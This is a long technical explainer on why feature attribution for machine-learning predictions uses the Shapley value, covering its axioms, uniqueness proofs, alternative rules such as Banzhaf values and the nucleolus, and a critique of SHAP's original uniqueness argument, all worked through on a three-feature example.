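# Why feature attribution uses the Shapley value, and how SHAP-IQ extends it to interactions

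## What does it mean to divide a prediction among features?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that represents its share of the output. The features might be the entries on a loan application, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a review. One of the leading approaches divides the output using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics about players who earn something together and then have to split it. The rule is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, and most people who encounter it in machine learning know it as SHAP.

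Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use the example of a model that predicts whether a Titanic passenger survived. Without any details about a passenger, the model puts the chance of survival at 32%. For an adult woman travelling third class, it predicts 67%. Their method divides this rise among her sex, ticket class and age. It attributes all of the increase to her sex, while her third-class ticket lowers the prediction and being an adult lowers it slightly.

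That answer was easy to get because the model was a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together one factor per feature, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per feature. Linear models are just as simple. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2013), a later paper by the same two computer scientists, uses the model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 as an example, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that each averages 0. At x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3, the contributions are +1 and −1. They cancel, so the prediction equals the model's average of 4 even though both features affect it.

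Feature attributions describe how a feature affects the model's prediction, which may differ from how it affects the real outcome. Even if the model relies heavily on a feature, changing that feature in real life may not change the outcome. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), calls confusion between the two effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains.

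### A prediction as a game

Most models that people want explained are not sums of separate effects. Here is about the smallest one that causes real trouble:

f(A, B, C) = 10A + 4B + 6AB + 12ABC

Each feature is either 0 or 1. In the input to explain, all three features are 1 and the output is 32. Of those 32 points, 10 clearly belong to A and 4 to B. Another 6 appear only when A and B are both 1, and the last 12 only when all three features are 1. To divide the prediction among the features, we have to decide how to split these 18 points.

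Measuring a feature's contribution requires knowing what the model would have produced without it, but a trained model usually can't leave an input blank. The simplest solution is to pick a reference input, called the baseline, and give every absent feature its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey list common choices, including all zeros, the population average and, for images, a blurred copy of the picture. Here the baseline is A = B = C = 0, where the output is 0. Other ways of making a feature absent can give different contributions.

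With absence settled, the model becomes a game in the technical sense. Write N for the set of all features, x for the input to explain and x′ for the baseline. A coalition S is any subset of the features, treated as present while the rest are absent. The game is the function v that gives each coalition its worth:

v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) − f(x′)

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this set-up Baseline Shapley, but defines it without subtracting f(x′). Subtracting f(x′) gives the empty coalition a value of 0 and does not change the difference in value between any two coalitions. The whole game in the example can be written as eight entries, one for each coalition.

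| Coalition S | v(S) |
|---|---|
| ∅ (none present) | 0 |
| A | 10 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B | 20 |
| A, C | 10 |
| B, C | 4 |
| A, B, C | 32 |

The word "game" is a little misleading, since nobody chooses a strategy. *A value for n-person games*, Shapley's 1953 paper, explicitly assumes that the worths of the coalitions adequately describe the situation, and feature attribution keeps this assumption. For a model, this means that the credits depend only on the table. Replacing A with A² in the formula leaves all eight entries unchanged, so the credits must stay the same too. The table also grows quickly. Ten features need 1,024 entries and twenty need more than a million, which is why so much of the later literature is about sampling.

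The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is the change in v when i joins S, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Each feature in the example has four marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the other two features.

| Feature | joins none | joins one other | joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 (with B), 10 (with C) | 28 |
| B | 4 | 10 (with A), 4 (with C) | 22 |
| C | 0 | 0 (with A), 0 (with B) | 12 |

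In an additive model, each row would repeat one number four times, and that number would be the feature's attribution. Here, A's contribution ranges from 10 to 28, depending on which other features are present. An attribution has to reduce each row to one score.

Nearly everyone in this literature starts by requiring that the scores add up to v(N), which is 32 here, so that the explanation accounts for the whole gap between the prediction and the baseline and nothing more. Game theorists call this efficiency. Lundberg and Lee (2017) call it local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi remark that one can see it as part of the framing of the problem, since the task was to divide the entire difference. That seems right, because scores that sum to something else might still be informative but would not be a division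 of the prediction.

### Why the obvious rules fail

One could start from the baseline and switch on each feature by itself. This gives the marginal contributions in the left-hand column, which are 10 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 14, which is 18 short.

One could instead start from the full input and switch off each feature by itself. This gives the values in the right-hand column (28, 22 and 12), which add up to 62. That is 30 too many.

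Both approaches appear among the 26 existing explanation methods that *Explaining by Removing* (2020) brings under one framework. Occlusion, which blanks out parts of an image, and PredDiff remove features individually. Univariate Predictors includes them individually, although it scores features over a whole dataset, not for one prediction.

Both errors come from how the rules count the 6 and the 12. Switching features on one at a time misses both amounts, because neither appears until at least two features are present, so the total is 18 too low. Switching features off one at a time removes the 6 when A is switched off and again when B is switched off, so this rule counts the 6 twice. It counts the 12 three times. The total therefore includes one extra 6 and two extra 12s, which makes it 30 too high.

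Rescaling either set of scores to sum to 32 makes it efficient, but doesn't determine which features should get the shared points. The rescaled scores from switching on are about 22.9 for A, 9.1 for B and 0 for C, even though switching C off lowers the output by 12. The rescaled scores from switching off are about 14.5, 11.4 and 6.2. So whether C appears to matter depends on which scores we rescale.

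Rescaling is sometimes impossible. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression (1 OR 1), whose result is 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still 1, so each value gets a contribution of 0 even though the result depends on them. No rescaling can make two zeros add up to 1. Switching on each value by itself from a baseline of 0 errs in the opposite direction, because each value gets a contribution of 1 and the total is 2. Adding features therefore undershoots and removing them overshoots when the features reinforce each other, but the reverse happens when they duplicate each other.

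A more promising method is to switch the features on one at a time, leave them on, and credit each with the change it brings. The credits always add up to the difference between the baseline prediction and the full prediction, because the steps lead from one to the other. In the order A, B, C, the credits are 10 for A, 10 for B and 12 for C. In the order C, B, A, they are 0 for C, 4 for B and 28 for A. Both sum to 32. Lundberg and Lee point out that the order matters whenever the model is non-linear or the features are not independent. Here it nearly triples A's score, because each shared term goes entirely to whichever of its features is switched on last. The prediction gives no reason to prefer one order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's credit over all of them.

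### Dividends

The disagreement so far is only about shared terms, so it helps to isolate them. In the example, we can read them off the formula. For a neural network, we have no such formula, but we can compute the same quantities from the table of v with a short procedure.

Call the dividend a(T) the part of v that appears only when every feature in T is present. To find it, take v(T) and subtract the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside T. Begin with the single features, whose dividends are simply their worths, and work upwards:

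- a(A) = 10, a(B) = 4, a(C) = 0
- a(AB) = 20 − 10 − 4 = 6
- a(AC) = 10 − 10 − 0 = 0
- a(BC) = 4 − 4 − 0 = 0
- a(ABC) = 32 − 10 − 4 − 0 − 6 − 0 − 0 = 12

These are the four coefficients of the formula, recovered without looking at it. The match is so neat because the features are binary, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. For other models the dividends need not resemble anything in the model's code, but the procedure works all the same. It never gets stuck and never faces a choice, so every game has exactly one set of dividends. There is also a direct formula, which adds and subtracts the worths of the coalitions W inside T with alternating signs:

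a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |W|) v(W), summed over all W ⊆ T

For all three features, that is 32 − (20 + 10 + 4) + (10 + 4 + 0) − 0 = 12, as before.

The name comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Mathematicians call the same numbers Möbius coefficients, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko call them interactions. A negative dividend indicates redundancy, where features together add less than the sum of their separate effects. In the OR example with a baseline of 0, each value by itself has a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of −1, which cancels the double counting. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over the possible values of a hidden input instead of fixing it at 0, so their dividends are a quarter of these.

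Going back from dividends to worths is just addition: v(S) is the sum of a(T) over all T inside S. Game theorists have a useful way of writing this. For any non-empty set T, the unanimity game on T is worth 1 to a coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition. The name suggests a committee in which a motion passes only if every member of T votes for it. Write this game as u_T. The example is then

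v = 10·u_A + 4·u_B + 6·u_AB + 12·u_ABC

The coalition of A and C, for example, contains A but not B, the pair AB or the full triple, so only the first term counts and the coalition is worth 10, which matches the table. Since every game has dividends, every game can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of unanimity games, with the dividends as the weights.

A rule that treats a sum of games term by term therefore needs only a way to divide unanimity games. In the unanimity game for T, features outside T never change the worth, and features inside T are interchangeable because the worth drops from 1 to 0 whichever of them is missing. It therefore seems fair to give the members of T equal shares. Dividing a(T) equally among the members of T, for every T, and adding up each feature's shares produces the Shapley value.

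### From game theory to machine learning

Shapley developed his value to study games, not to explain predictions. In his 1953 paper, he asked how much the prospect of having to play a game is worth to a player, because a theory that cannot value that prospect can analyse only fairly simple situations. He gave three axioms and showed that they determine the value uniquely.

Statisticians took up the idea before machine-learning researchers did. Sundararajan and Najmi trace one line of work that uses the Shapley value to divide R² among the variables of a linear regression. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the regression accounts for. The method refits the regression on different subsets of the variables. The result measures each variable's importance over the whole dataset, but doesn't explain why one applicant was refused.

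Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions. In 2009 they also retrained the model for every subset of features. In their 2010 paper, they instead kept the trained model and averaged its output over the possible values of the hidden features. They derived the Shapley value from interactions rather than from Shapley's axioms. After defining the interactions, they argued that the features involved in one are equally responsible for it, because it would not exist without any one of them. They therefore split each interaction equally among its features, and proved that the result is the Shapley value. They also replaced the exponential calculation with random sampling. In their 2013 paper, they made the sampling more efficient and added a way to average a feature's contributions over many predictions. They also tested the explanations on 122 participants, and the explanations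 seemed to improve the participants' understanding of a model.

The idea became widely known through Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which began by comparing what six existing methods produce. Three of them already used Shapley's equations. Of the others, LIME fits a simple linear model around the prediction, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee observed that, despite these differences, all six describe a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature present. They argued that, once one has decided how to represent missing features, only one explanation of this form has local accuracy and two further properties, and its numbers are the Shapley values.

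## Which axioms single out the Shapley value?

Averaging over every order is reasonable when we have no reason to prefer one, but other rules are reasonable too. The stronger argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. To choose between axioms, we need to know what each one requires and which rules it excludes.

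### The four axioms

An attribution rule takes a game v and returns a score φᵢ(v) for each feature i. The usual list has four axioms. Shapley's 1953 paper had three, because he combined efficiency and the null player axiom into one.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N), which is 32 in the example.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
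- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for any two games v and w on the same features.

Symmetry requires that features with interchangeable effects on the model's output get equal attributions. The two values in the OR example are interchangeable, so with a baseline of 0 each must get 1/2. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the justification for this axiom obvious, but it is the one that people working on explanations have most often wanted to drop.

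The null player axiom gives no credit to a feature that never changes the output. It does not apply to feature C, because three of C's four marginal contributions are zero but the fourth is 12.

Additivity is easiest to understand with a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees. A rule that satisfies all four axioms lets us attribute each tree's output separately and average the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi defend additivity by pointing out that attributions force a non-linear function into a linear form, so they should at least preserve any linear structure the function already has.

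### Three ways to calculate it

The example has six possible orders. Each row below credits every feature with the change it brings when we switch it on.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 22 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 22 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 17 | 11 | 4 |

The Shapley values are therefore 17, 11 and 4.

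There is some repetition in the table. A gets 28 in both of the orders that put it last, because its credit depends only on which features come before it and not on how they are arranged. We can therefore count orders instead of listing them. If the features in S come before i, there are |S|! ways to arrange them and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the features after i, where n is the number of features. This gives the formula over coalitions:

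φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S that do not contain i

With three features, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each single feature and 1/3 for joining both others. A's Shapley value is therefore 10/3 + 16/6 + 10/6 + 28/3 = 17. The two coalitions of size one have a combined weight of 1/3, so each coalition size has the same total weight. This is true for any number of features.

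The third form is the equal division of dividends, written as a formula:

φᵢ(v) = Σ a(T)/|T|, summed over all T that contain i

Splitting a(T) equally among the members of T gives the same result as averaging over orders, because the member of T that comes last in an order receives all of a(T), and each member comes last equally often.

### Why no other rule satisfies all four

The proof starts with the unanimity game on T, multiplied by some number c. The null player condition gives 0 to every feature outside T, symmetry gives equal scores to the features inside it, and efficiency makes those scores add up to c. These three axioms therefore determine every score in this game, and each member of T gets c/|T|.

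Every other game is a sum of games like this, with the dividends as the values of c. By additivity, the score in the whole game must be the sum of the scores in those games.

| Piece of the game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, needs A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, needs B | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 6, needs A and B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 12, needs A, B and C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 17 | 11 | 4 |

So far, we know that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. We also need to check that this rule does satisfy them:

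- It is efficient because it hands out every dividend in full, and the dividends add up to v(N).
- It gives a null player nothing because, when T contains i, a(T) is a sum of i's marginal contributions with alternating signs. If they are all 0, so is the dividend.
- It is symmetric because swapping two interchangeable features leaves the table of v unchanged, and the dividends come from the table.
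- It is additive because the dividends of v + w are the dividends of v plus those of w.

### Young's theorem

This proof relies heavily on additivity, which is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a principle of fairness because it applies to every pair of games, including pairs of models that nobody would want to add together.

In 1985, the game theorist Peyton Young kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms, dummy and linearity, with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w) whenever i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w. If a feature matters at least as much in every context in a new version of a model, for example, its score must not fall. Young proved that the Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies these three axioms.

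His condition implies that a feature's score depends only on its own marginal contributions. If these are the same in two games, we can apply the condition in both directions, so the feature has the same score in both. Dividends of coalitions that do not contain the feature do not affect its marginal contributions, so we can delete those dividends when working out its score.

In the example, C belongs only to the triple. Deleting everything else leaves a game worth 12 in which all three features are interchangeable, so C gets 4.

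To find B's score, we delete A's own 10 points, which leaves a game worth 22. C still gets 4, since C's marginal contributions have not changed. To find A's score in this smaller game, we delete B's own 4 points as well. That leaves 18 points, of which C gets 4. A and B are now interchangeable, so they get 7 each. In the game worth 22, A still gets 7 and C gets 4, so B gets the remaining 11. B therefore gets 11 in the full game too, and efficiency leaves 17 for A.

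The general proof uses the same argument, by induction on the number of non-zero dividends. If there are none, all features are interchangeable and get 0. If a feature is missing from at least one coalition with a non-zero dividend, deleting that dividend produces a simpler game whose answer we already know. The features that belong to every coalition with a non-zero dividend are interchangeable, so they split what remains equally.

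The null player condition follows from the other axioms. A null player has the same marginal contributions as it would in a game where every coalition is worth 0, so it gets the same score as in that game. Efficiency and symmetry together make every score in that game 0, whereas efficiency alone would allow two players to score 5 and −5.

### What each axiom excludes

Removing any one of the four original axioms lets in other rules. Here is what some of them do to the example.

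| Axiom removed | A rule that keeps the others | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 17 | 11 | 4 | 32 |
| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 16 | 10 | 3 | 29 |
| Null player | Equal division | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 32 |
| Symmetry | Fixed order A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 12 | 32 |

Without additivity, the main alternative to the Shapley value is the nucleolus, which minimizes the largest amount by which any coalition is under-credited. Scoring each feature by switching it on alone, then rescaling the scores, also violates additivity.

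Equal division is plainly a poor way to explain a prediction, but subtler rules also violate the null player condition. Suppose we give each feature what it produces by itself and divide the remaining 18 points equally. The scores are 16, 10 and 6. C gets 2 of the 6 points that A and B produce together, even though it has no part in them. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, consider a rule that scores each player by the average worth of the coalitions it belongs to. In their three-player game worth 8, the scores are 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to 15.25. The rule would also give credit to a feature that the model ignores, because the feature belongs to coalitions that do well without it.

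#### The Banzhaf value and semivalues

The Banzhaf value, a more serious alternative, averages a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other features, weighting each coalition equally. For A, this gives (10 + 16 + 10 + 28)/4 = 16.

In terms of dividends, each member of T receives a(T)/2^(|T| − 1). A pair still divides its whole dividend, but each member of a triple receives a quarter, which leaves a quarter unassigned. In the example, the triple's dividend is 12, so the scores fall 3 short. The unassigned share grows with the size of the group, and five features that only work together would receive 5/16 of their dividend between them.

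Both rules are semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions where the weight depends only on the size of the coalition that the feature joins. Every semivalue satisfies symmetry, the null player condition and additivity, so by the uniqueness proof, the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. Gevaert and Saeys list several attribution methods that use other weights, including WeightedSHAP and a Banzhaf method for tree models.

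The best argument for the Banzhaf value is that it is less sensitive to noise. Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia made this argument in *Data Banzhaf* (2023), where the players are training examples and the worth of a coalition is the performance of a model trained on it. Training involves randomness, so a coalition's worth changes from run to run. Wang and Jia proved that, among all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest error in v before the ranking of two clearly different players can flip.

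To see why, suppose each entry in the table has independent noise of the same size. A weighted average has the least noise when the weights are equal, as they are in the Banzhaf value. With n features, the Shapley value puts 1/n of its weight on a feature joining the empty coalition and another 1/n on it joining all the others, so noise in those few entries does not average out. With ten features, the noise in a Shapley value is about 3.4 times as large as in a Banzhaf value.

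I don't think this carries over well to explaining a prediction. A trained model usually gives the same output for the same input, so noise comes mainly from sampling replacement values to estimate a coalition's worth, and more samples will reduce it. Dividing a prediction also requires scores that add up, while a ranking is enough for choosing which training examples to keep.

#### Unequal features

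Dropping symmetry lets us treat features differently even when they have the same effect on the output. One simple way is to give each feature a positive weight and split every dividend among its members in proportion to their weights, which produces the weighted Shapley values. If A has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, A gets 10 + 4 + 6 = 20, B gets 9 and C gets 3.

Another way is to favour some orders over others. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) weight the orders by any probability distribution instead of equally. They are mainly interested in causes. If one feature completely determines another, the two may carry identical information about the prediction, and symmetry then forces them to share the credit equally. We might prefer to give all of it to the cause, which we can do by using only orders in which the cause comes first.

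They tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, and divided the model's accuracy over the whole dataset among the features, instead of a single prediction. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3% of the accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and hours worked, so when it comes first, it gets credit for information that these features would otherwise supply. Neither score is wrong, but someone checking the model for discrimination would draw different conclusions from them.

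Aaron Fisher's *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* gives a medical example of why to weight some orders more than others. Doctors almost always examine a patient's arm before taking an X-ray. The examination may be very informative at that point but add almost nothing once the X-ray is available. Averaging equally over both orders gives half the weight to a sequence that rarely happens.

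His worked example uses made-up probabilities for COVID-19 screening. The prediction rises from 0.10 to 0.98 after the analyst learns that the patient has no cough, a fever and a positive swab. The fever's Shapley value is about 0.07. If we use only the orders in which the swab comes last, the fever's value rises to 0.10.

Fisher also explains why symmetry is easier to defend in its original setting. When the players are members of a team, we can subtract the cost of recruiting each one from the team's earnings, and then the order in which they join is arbitrary. But when a model uses an X-ray to predict a probability, we can't subtract the price of the X-ray from the prediction.

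The weighted averages of Frye and colleagues are the only rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity (a slightly stronger version of additivity) and the null player condition, and that never give a negative score to a feature whose marginal contributions are never negative. Frye and colleagues claim that the first three conditions are enough, but other rules satisfy those too. For example, we could split the 6 points that A and B produce together by giving 12 to A and −6 to B, and divide everything else equally. The scores would be 26, 2 and 4, and the first three conditions would still hold. But B's smallest marginal contribution is 4, so no weighting of the orders can give it a score of 2.

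### Is symmetry redundant in SHAP?

Lundberg and Lee based their uniqueness theorem on three properties of an explanation: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is Young's efficiency axiom, with the baseline output written as a separate constant. Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity axiom, stated for two models instead of two games.

Missingness differs from the null player condition. It gives a score of 0 to a feature that is absent from the input we are explaining, such as a word that does not occur in a review, whereas a null player is present but has no effect. All three features in the example are present, so missingness does not constrain their scores.

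Symmetry is missing from the list. Lundberg and Lee wrote that this remaining axiom of Young's is redundant in their setting and gave a proof in the paper's supplement. A later paper they co-wrote, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), also claims that the three properties are enough.

We can test this by crediting the features in the fixed order A, B, C, which gives 10, 10 and 12:

- The scores add up to 32, so the rule has local accuracy.
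- If a feature is absent, we skip it and give it 0, so the rule has missingness.
- Each score is one particular marginal contribution. If all of a feature's marginal contributions stay the same or increase, that one cannot fall, so the rule has consistency.

These are not the Shapley values, so the claim is false. Sundararajan and Najmi pointed this out with the product x₁x₂x₃, where all three features are 1. The fixed order gives all the credit to the last feature, but the Shapley value gives each a third. Fisher proved that any weighted average over orders has the stated properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a full proof with a game worth 1 with either feature alone and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, yet a fixed order gives one 2 and the other 1.

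Fisher and van Batenburg trace the mistake to the same place, around equation 9 of the supplement. The proof swaps two features and assumes that their scores swap too. That is true only if a feature's name cannot affect its score, which already assumes a form of symmetry.

Fisher discussed the problem with Lundberg while writing his comment. He mentions the SHAP authors' errata only when discussing a different error, a typo in the formula for the Shapley value. As printed, the formula requires the factorial of −1 when every feature is present. Van Batenburg shows that it can also give wrong scores when a feature is absent, with a total of 1 instead of 2.

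The three properties allow stranger rules than these. One such rule starts with the Shapley values and, whenever all the features are present, moves 5 points from B to A regardless of the model. The example's scores become 22, 6 and 4. They still add up to 32, and adding a constant to a feature's score cannot violate consistency. But for a model that ignores its inputs, this rule gives A a score of 5 and B a score of −5. So without symmetry, the properties don't guarantee that an unused feature gets 0. Fisher left open whether every rule with the three properties is a weighted average over orders. This rule is a counterexample, because any such average gives an unused feature 0.

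Adding symmetry repairs the theorem, but it must be worded so that it doesn't conflict with missingness and local accuracy. Suppose that two features have the same effect but one is absent from the input. Missingness gives the absent feature 0, so symmetry gives the other 0, and local accuracy fails. Van Batenburg avoids this by applying symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present, then treating those features as the players in a game and using Young's theorem.

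This changes the argument for SHAP's scores but not the scores themselves, which were always meant to be the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, but asymmetric Shapley values satisfy both. Weighting all the orders equally therefore needs its own justification.

Consistency does exclude some methods that people have used, such as Saabas values, which are discussed in *Explainable AI for Trees*. This method follows an input down a decision tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. Suppose that A and B are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a tree outputs 80 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the tree splits on B first, the average for an input where both are 1 goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so A gets 40. Suppose we then add 10 to the output whenever A is 1, and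 the new tree splits on A first. The average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so A gets only 25. A's score has fallen by 15 even though all of its marginal contributions have risen by 5. Using the same feature order for every model avoids this problem.

Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that works backwards through the layers of a neural network, can also violate symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies x₁ by x₂, then multiplies the result by x₃. If all the features are 1 and the baseline is 0, Deep SHAP gives half of the credit to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others. If the model multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets half instead. Both models compute the same function, for which the Shapley value of each feature is a third.

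### The Shapley value as a regression

We can also reach the Shapley value by fitting a line. Suppose we want to approximate the whole table of v with one number per feature, so that the approximate worth of a coalition is the sum of its members' scores. No choice of numbers will match every entry unless the model is additive. Abraham Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988 that the Shapley values give the best approximation in a particular sense. They minimise

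Σ k(S) · [v(S) − Σ φᵢ over i in S]²

over all coalitions except the empty one and N, as long as the scores add up to v(N). The weights are

k(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions with the same size as S. With three features, all six coalitions have a weight of 1/3, so we can compare the rules by simply adding up the squared errors.

| Coalition | v(S) | Sum of Shapley values | Error |
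|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 17 | −7 |
| B | 4 | 11 | −7 |
| C | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| A, B | 20 | 28 | −8 |
| A, C | 10 | 21 | −11 |
| B, C | 4 | 15 | −11 |

The squared errors add up to 420. For the fixed order A, B, C, they add up to 648.

The axioms explain the choice of weights. Any weights that depend only on coalition size produce a rule with efficiency, symmetry and additivity, so only the null player condition constrains the choice further. For example, in a game with features A, B and C, let a coalition be worth 1 if it contains both A and B, and 0 otherwise. C adds nothing to any coalition, so its score should be 0. The weights above give it 0, but weighting pairs twice as heavily as single features gives it −1/9.

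With more features, the weights are far from equal. For ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Very small and very large coalitions are the most informative about individual features, because almost all the other features are absent in the small ones and present in the large ones.

Lundberg and Lee arrived at the same weights through machine learning, and noted the parallel with the 1988 result, which they came across while preparing their paper. They started from LIME, which also fits a weighted linear model to versions of the input with some features removed. LIME's designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, so its scores generally differ from the Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper that led to SHAP, had already proposed using axioms to justify such choices. The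 2017 paper removes LIME's complexity penalty, uses squared error and replaces LIME's weights with k(S), called the Shapley kernel. The resulting method is KernelSHAP.

In practice, KernelSHAP draws a sample of coalitions, runs the model on each with the absent features replaced, and solves the weighted regression. The formula for k(S) gives infinite weight to the empty coalition and to N, which forces the fit to match the baseline and the prediction exactly. Building these two constraints into the equations avoids the infinities. Using every coalition would give the exact Shapley values but would require 2ⁿ model evaluations.

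KernelSHAP uses every run of the model to help estimate all the scores at once, which is its advantage over sampling each feature's marginal contributions separately. Lundberg and Lee compared the two approaches on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 out of 100, repeating each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of model runs, particularly with regularisation, which pushes small scores towards 0.

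A reviewer for NeurIPS 2017, where the paper was published, called the proof in the supplement incomplete. The Shapley values and the regression scores are both linear functions of the table of v, so the reviewer expected a check that every entry has the same coefficient in both. The code compared only the final scores for a specific model, with up to 10 inputs. The reviewer later wrote that the issues had been corrected, but van Batenburg still found the published proof incomplete and wrote out a full one.

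The Banzhaf value also comes from a regression. If we give all eight coalitions equal weight, drop the two constraints and allow any constant term, the best fit for the example has slopes of 16, 10 and 3 and a constant of −4.5. It predicts 24.5 for the full input and −4.5 for the baseline, while the model's actual outputs are 32 and 0. This line is closer to the table on average than the Shapley line, but it is wrong about the two outputs whose difference we set out to explain.

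## Why not the nucleolus or the core?

The errors in the regression table have a second meaning. A produces 10 points by itself and the Shapley value gives it 17, so the error of −7 means that A gets 7 points more than it produces alone. Game theorists call this quantity the excess. For an allocation x, meaning a set of credits that add up to v(N), the excess of a coalition S is

e(S, x) = v(S) − Σ xᵢ over i in S

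A positive excess means that the features in S together get less credit than the model outputs when only they are present. The Shapley value minimises a weighted sum of the squared excesses, whereas the core and the nucleolus are based on keeping the largest excess as small as possible.

### From the core to the nucleolus

The core is the set of allocations in which no coalition has a positive excess. In the example, this requires at least 10 points for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. A and B together must get at least 20 of the 32 points, which leaves at most 12 for C. Similarly, B can get at most 22 and A at most 28. Every allocation within these ranges is in the core, including the Shapley values but also 20 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C. The lowest and highest values in each range are the scores from switching the feature on by itself and switching it off by itself, both of which the first section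 rejected as attributions.

Some games have an empty core. In the OR example with a baseline of 0, each value produces 1 by itself, so each would need a credit of at least 1, but there is only 1 point to divide. The least core, which is the set of allocations that minimize the largest excess, is never empty. For OR, it contains only the equal split, which leaves each value with an excess of 1/2.

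To find the least core of the main example, suppose every coalition gets at least t points more than it is worth. Then A gets at least 10 + t, B at least 4 + t and C at least t, which makes at least 14 + 3t in total. The total is 32, so t can be at most 6, and at t = 6 the only possible credits are 16, 10 and 6. These credits also give each pair at least 6 points more than it is worth, so they are the least core.

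| Coalition | v(S) | Excess at the Shapley values (17, 11, 4) | Excess at (16, 10, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −7 | −6 |
| B | 4 | −7 | −6 |
| C | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| A, B | 20 | −8 | −6 |
| A, C | 10 | −11 | −12 |
| B, C | 4 | −11 | −12 |

In larger games, the least core often contains many allocations. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, picks one by minimising the second-largest excess, then the third-largest, and so on until only one remains. The first step is enough in the example, so the nucleolus is (16, 10, 6). Strictly speaking, this is the prenucleolus, the version that permits negative credit. Feature attribution requires this version because a feature can lower the output.

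Giving each feature what it produces alone and sharing the rest equally led to the same three numbers in the previous section. The nucleolus matches that rule here because the single features are among the coalitions with the largest excess. The two rules differ when a feature contributes nothing. Without the 12ABC term, C would be a null player and the nucleolus would give it 0, but the other rule would still give it an equal share of the rest.

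### A second uniqueness theorem

The nucleolus also has a uniqueness theorem, which A. I. Sobolev proved in 1975 for rules that assign one allocation to every game, whatever its number of players. Two of his axioms are mild. A player's name must not affect its credit, and if we rescale a game or give one player a fixed bonus in every coalition it joins, the credits must change to match. The third axiom, which restricts the rule most, requires that if some players take their credits and leave, applying the rule to the remaining players gives them the same credits as before.

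Suppose A takes its 16 points, leaving 16 for B and C. In the reduced game in Sobolev's axiom, B and C can still each work with A, as long as A gets its 16 points. B is worth 4 alone, and 20 − 16 = 4 with A's help. C is worth 0 alone and −6 with A's help, so its worth is 0. With two players left, the nucleolus gives each its own worth plus half of what remains. Here 12 of the 16 points remain, so B gets 10 and C gets 6, as before.

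The Shapley values fail this test. If A takes 17 points, 15 are left for B and C. B alone is worth 4 and C alone is worth 0, so splitting the other 11 equally gives B 9.5 and C 5.5, instead of their original Shapley values of 11 and 4.

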